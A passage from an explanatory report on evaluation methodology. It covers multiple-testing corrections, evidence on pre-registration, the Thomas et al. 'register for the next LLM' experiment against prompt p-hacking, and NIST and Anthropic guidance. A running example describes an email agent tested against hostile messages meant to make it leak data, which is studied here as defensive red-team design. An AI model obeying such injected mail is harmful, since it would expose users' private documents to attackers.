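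Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also registered three code flaws as predictors of the cost of fixing code, and applied the Holm correction separately for each model. Two of the flaws were significant after correction for all three models, and the third for none. Treating all nine tests as one family would have given the same result. They treated the remaining 42 tests as exploratory and corrected them together, across all the models, with Benjamini–Hochberg. This raised one p-value from 0.041 to 0.064, so they don't call that result significant. Bonferroni would have multiplied the p-value by 42.

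Leaderboards involve many comparisons even when nobody reports a test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software for comparing models and applies it to a published table of nine older models' scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question test of general knowledge. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

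This result depends on the choice of error rate. The three gaps have uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so they would count as significant without a correction. They would also be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the other 33 comparisons are so clear. The size of the test family hardly matters. Holm would give the same result with only the eight neighbouring pairs, since the three doubtful gaps are the last ones left in both cases.

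Chandrahas had only the total scores, so had to compare the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, so Chandrahas considers at most three of the eight gaps doubtful. That limit holds only if the questions are independent. If questions on the same subject tend to be easy or hard for the same model, the uncertainty is larger and more than three gaps could be doubtful.

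## Does pre-registration make the findings more reliable?

Researchers in medicine and psychology have used pre-registration much longer than AI evaluators have, so most of the evidence comes from them. Vaccaro describes the problem they hoped to solve, which is that many published results did not hold up when the experiments were repeated. In a project completed in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology experiments. 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

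### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

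Chance can hardly explain such a large drop, but other things changed besides registration. Standard treatment had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and earlier researchers may have already tested the most promising ideas. Journals had also tightened their reporting standards. A comparison of trials before and after 2000 can't separate these causes.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports from the same period. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. However, the format not only commits researchers to a plan but also prevents the journal from rejecting the paper for a disappointing result. Many of the registered reports also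 repeated earlier studies, perhaps because the researchers doubted the original findings.

Vaccaro concludes from early evidence of this kind that the reforms are working. But when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, they did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the registered group. The registered studies did have larger samples. The journal's promise to publish may explain much of the difference that Scheel and colleagues found.

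In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues that had seemed to offer stronger support for pre-registration. Four laboratories had tested 16 new effects with registered plans, large samples and open materials, and 86% of replication attempts succeeded. The journal's stated reasons included that the paper described unregistered analyses as registered, and that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. Even without these faults, the study couldn't have shown what registration contributed, because it had no comparison group of unregistered experiments.

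The evidence makes it plausible that pre-registration reduces false positives, but is not enough to estimate reliably by how much. Nobody knows which published findings are true, so a drop in positive results could mean either that there were fewer false positives or that researchers were testing less promising ideas.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this difficulty by using questions with known answers. It studies research in which a language model labels texts and researchers then run statistics on the labels. A researcher who wants a particular conclusion can reword the prompt until the labels support it. This is a form of p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Ordinary pre-registration offers limited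 protection, because researchers can run secret trials before registering.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available at registration, nobody can tune a prompt on it beforehand.

They tested this on two tasks. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so every "AI" label is presumably an error. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days, and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so if models chose it in a clear majority, the results would wrongly suggest that people had started eating less.

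Thomas and colleagues ran 11 fixed configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, rather than searching for the most misleading prompt. Some configurations changed the prompt, for example by suggesting that polished wording may be a sign of AI. Others raised the temperature or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least 3 percentage points above the true value. The hack transferred if the same configuration also reached that threshold on the next released model that gave enough valid answers. The protocol would have blocked hacks that didn't transfer.

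| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the hacks were independent. The 23 hacks in the first task come from only 12 models and all involve the same 100 reviews.

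The percentages also need a baseline, because most configurations fail to produce a false result on most models. One can be calculated from the published results for each model and configuration. With the food diaries, configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), and configurations that had failed on the first model worked on the next in 31 of 129 (24%). Success on the old model was therefore almost no help in predicting success on the new one. With the peer reviews, the figures were 6 of 23 (26%) and 16 of 163 (10%), so searching on the old model did give some advantage.

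Many of the food-diary hacks may have succeeded by luck. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided significance test would require 59 out of 100, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. They chose the lower threshold of 53 to make small shifts detectable. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol stops a researcher from exploiting lucky results, but it provides less evidence about prompts that strongly bias a model.

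They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not produce one on Grok. This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven cases and one pair of models. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the share blocked would run from 42% to nearly 100%. Grok also gave false results with four configurations that had not worked on GPT-5.4. A researcher who waited for Grok and then searched could have reported any of these four, so the protection comes from committing in advance, not from the newer model being harder to mislead.

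A researcher might try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration with the strongest effect, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol would still have blocked at least 60% of hacks. When Thomas and colleagues considered each provider's models separately, it blocked at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the protocol also suppresses real effects by resampling the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect again about as often as the original model did on another sample. They conclude that the protocol causes no detectable loss of power, but they base this on overlapping confidence intervals, which don't rule out a small loss.

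The main drawback is having to wait for the next model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days.

### When the question is about one particular model

In both tasks, the model is a measuring instrument. Humans wrote the 2020 reviews no matter which model reads them, so a result that disappears with a new model was probably false. In a security evaluation, the model is usually part of what the evaluators are testing. If the mail filter reduces successful attacks on today's agent but not on an agent built with the next model, the first result may have been a false positive, or the two models may respond differently to hostile mail. The company also has to decide whether to use the filter for the agent its customers use now.

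For that decision, held-out scenario families give the company data that nobody could have used for tuning, as the unreleased model does for Thomas and colleagues. The company can still use the next-model rule for three narrower purposes.

If a language model decides which attacks succeeded, its prompt may happen to favour one arm of the experiment. The company could pre-register that the next qualifying model will regrade the stored transcripts with the same prompt. If the filter's benefit disappears, the original grades are suspect. The new grader could also be worse, so it should first have to agree with human judgements on a set of labelled transcripts. Thomas and colleagues recommend this kind of entry condition, and also suggest limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid outputs. They discarded a model's results when more than half its outputs were invalid, and two Google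 models produced no usable results on the food diaries.

The rule also suits general claims, such as the claim that an attack technique works on current models from all the leading developers. If the company knows it will soon upgrade its agent, it can register a repeat of the experiment now and run it when the new model arrives.

Data from real use can serve the same purpose without a change of model. OpenAI, for example, locked its predictions for GPT-5.4 before it saw usage data. The mail company could predict how many messages its filter will block in the first month and how many of those will be harmless, and compare the forecast with the results. This would test whether its scenarios resemble real mail, which even a perfect held-out set can't show. It would work better for false alarms than for missed attacks, because customers complain about blocked invoices but may never notice a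 stolen bank statement.

### Objections to registration

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that pre-registration does little for research with a weak theory. If a theory doesn't clearly imply the hypothesis being tested, even a flawless test provides little evidence about the theory. There is also little reason to expect that writing the plan down early will produce a better theory.

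The objection is correct, and it applies to security too. Even an excellent pre-registered test that uses fixed messages provides little evidence about how a system would handle an attacker who adapts, so the mail company still needs people who understand attackers to write the scenarios.

Critics also call any single registered design arbitrary, since another prompt or model might have given a different result. Vaccaro agrees that this is a limitation and suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For a security claim, the worst case is often more informative, because an attacker will look for it.

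Another worry is that pre-registration slows evaluations down. Vaccaro concedes that a full registration takes more careful planning, and that researchers may have to report an analysis they later recognise as poor. But they can add a better analysis if they explain the change. If criminals are already using an attack, the company should fix the vulnerability first and measure the improvement later, since one successful attack is enough to justify a fix. Routine release tests are less urgent. A company that tests a new filter every month can reuse most of its plan, updating only the version numbers and scenarios and adding whatever it has learned since.

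Registration could also discourage open-ended red teaming. Vaccaro's template leaves researchers free to explore, and Vaccaro adds that a surprising result becomes more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it. But researchers may have less incentive to explore, because Vaccaro also wants journals and conferences to encourage or require registration, and reviewers to treat unregistered findings as exploratory or preliminary. A successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable even if nobody planned the attack, so it would be a mistake to call the finding preliminary. Publishers could avoid this by asking for registration only when a paper reports a success rate or compares systems.

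A published plan can reveal attacks and end up in the next model's training data. The sealed registrations and hashes described earlier prevent both, but public registries make it harder to register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A company that publishes only hashes avoids both checks, so it could hash 20 plans and later reveal one.

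The mail company can get most of both benefits by registering the hypothesis, endpoints and analysis in readable form and including only a hash of the hostile messages. When the embargo ends, readers can see the plan without seeing the messages.

Finally, a plan may be too vague to constrain the researchers, or they may ignore it. Researchers depart from their plans even in medicine. For the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The retracted paper by Protzko and colleagues shows that even specialists in research methods can claim to have pre-registered more than they did.

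Thomas and colleagues suggest that a registration should be specific enough for a stranger reading it to decide whether any new model qualifies. The mail company could test its whole plan the same way by giving it to a colleague outside the team, along with some invented results. If the colleague calculates a different reduction from the one the team gets, the plan is too vague.

A team can ignore its plan however it is worded, so somebody has to compare the plan with the report, which is possible only if a dated plan exists. Publishing the code and data afterwards lets others reproduce the final analysis but, as Vaccaro notes, doesn't reveal the prompts, models and settings that the researchers tried and abandoned. Some machine-learning researchers still consider it sufficient.

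### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this, mostly for simpler tests than the mail company's. NIST published its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging. Its announcement doesn't mention pre-registration or held-out data. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty at length and is the source of the distinction used earlier between benchmark and generalized accuracy. NIST plans more voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

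*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The document's glossary describes pre-registration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work with the model begins. This is weaker than what researchers usually mean by pre-registration, because a team could satisfy it with an internal meeting, without a public registry or a date that outsiders can check.

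The document is more specific about held-out data. It calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation, the process of getting a model to show what it can do. It recommends three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of items | Adjusting prompts and settings |
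| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of items | Final results only |

The International Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. They would suit the mail company poorly, because its evaluation set would have only six to nine of the 30 families. By the simple formula used earlier, the smallest reduction the company could reliably detect with eight families is about 17 points, compared with about 11 points with the planned 20. The Network also asks only that the sets contain separate items, so two wordings of the same fake invoice could still end up in different sets.

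On uncertainty, the document recommends that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items. The mail experiment combines red teaming, a test of agents and the design of a new evaluation, all of which are outside the document's scope, although the document says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

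Companies have begun to publish their own recommendations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers tests of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely. It observes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company prioritizes three steps: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Neither pre-registration nor held-out data is among them. The first step overlaps with pre-registration, but without a dated record, readers have to trust that the definition came first.

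Ryan also reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones, which is why the mail company has a usefulness endpoint. Anthropic also warns that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and respond badly by the fifth. All the mail company's scenarios consist of a single hostile message, so its registered claim shouldn't extend to attackers who build up trust over several messages.
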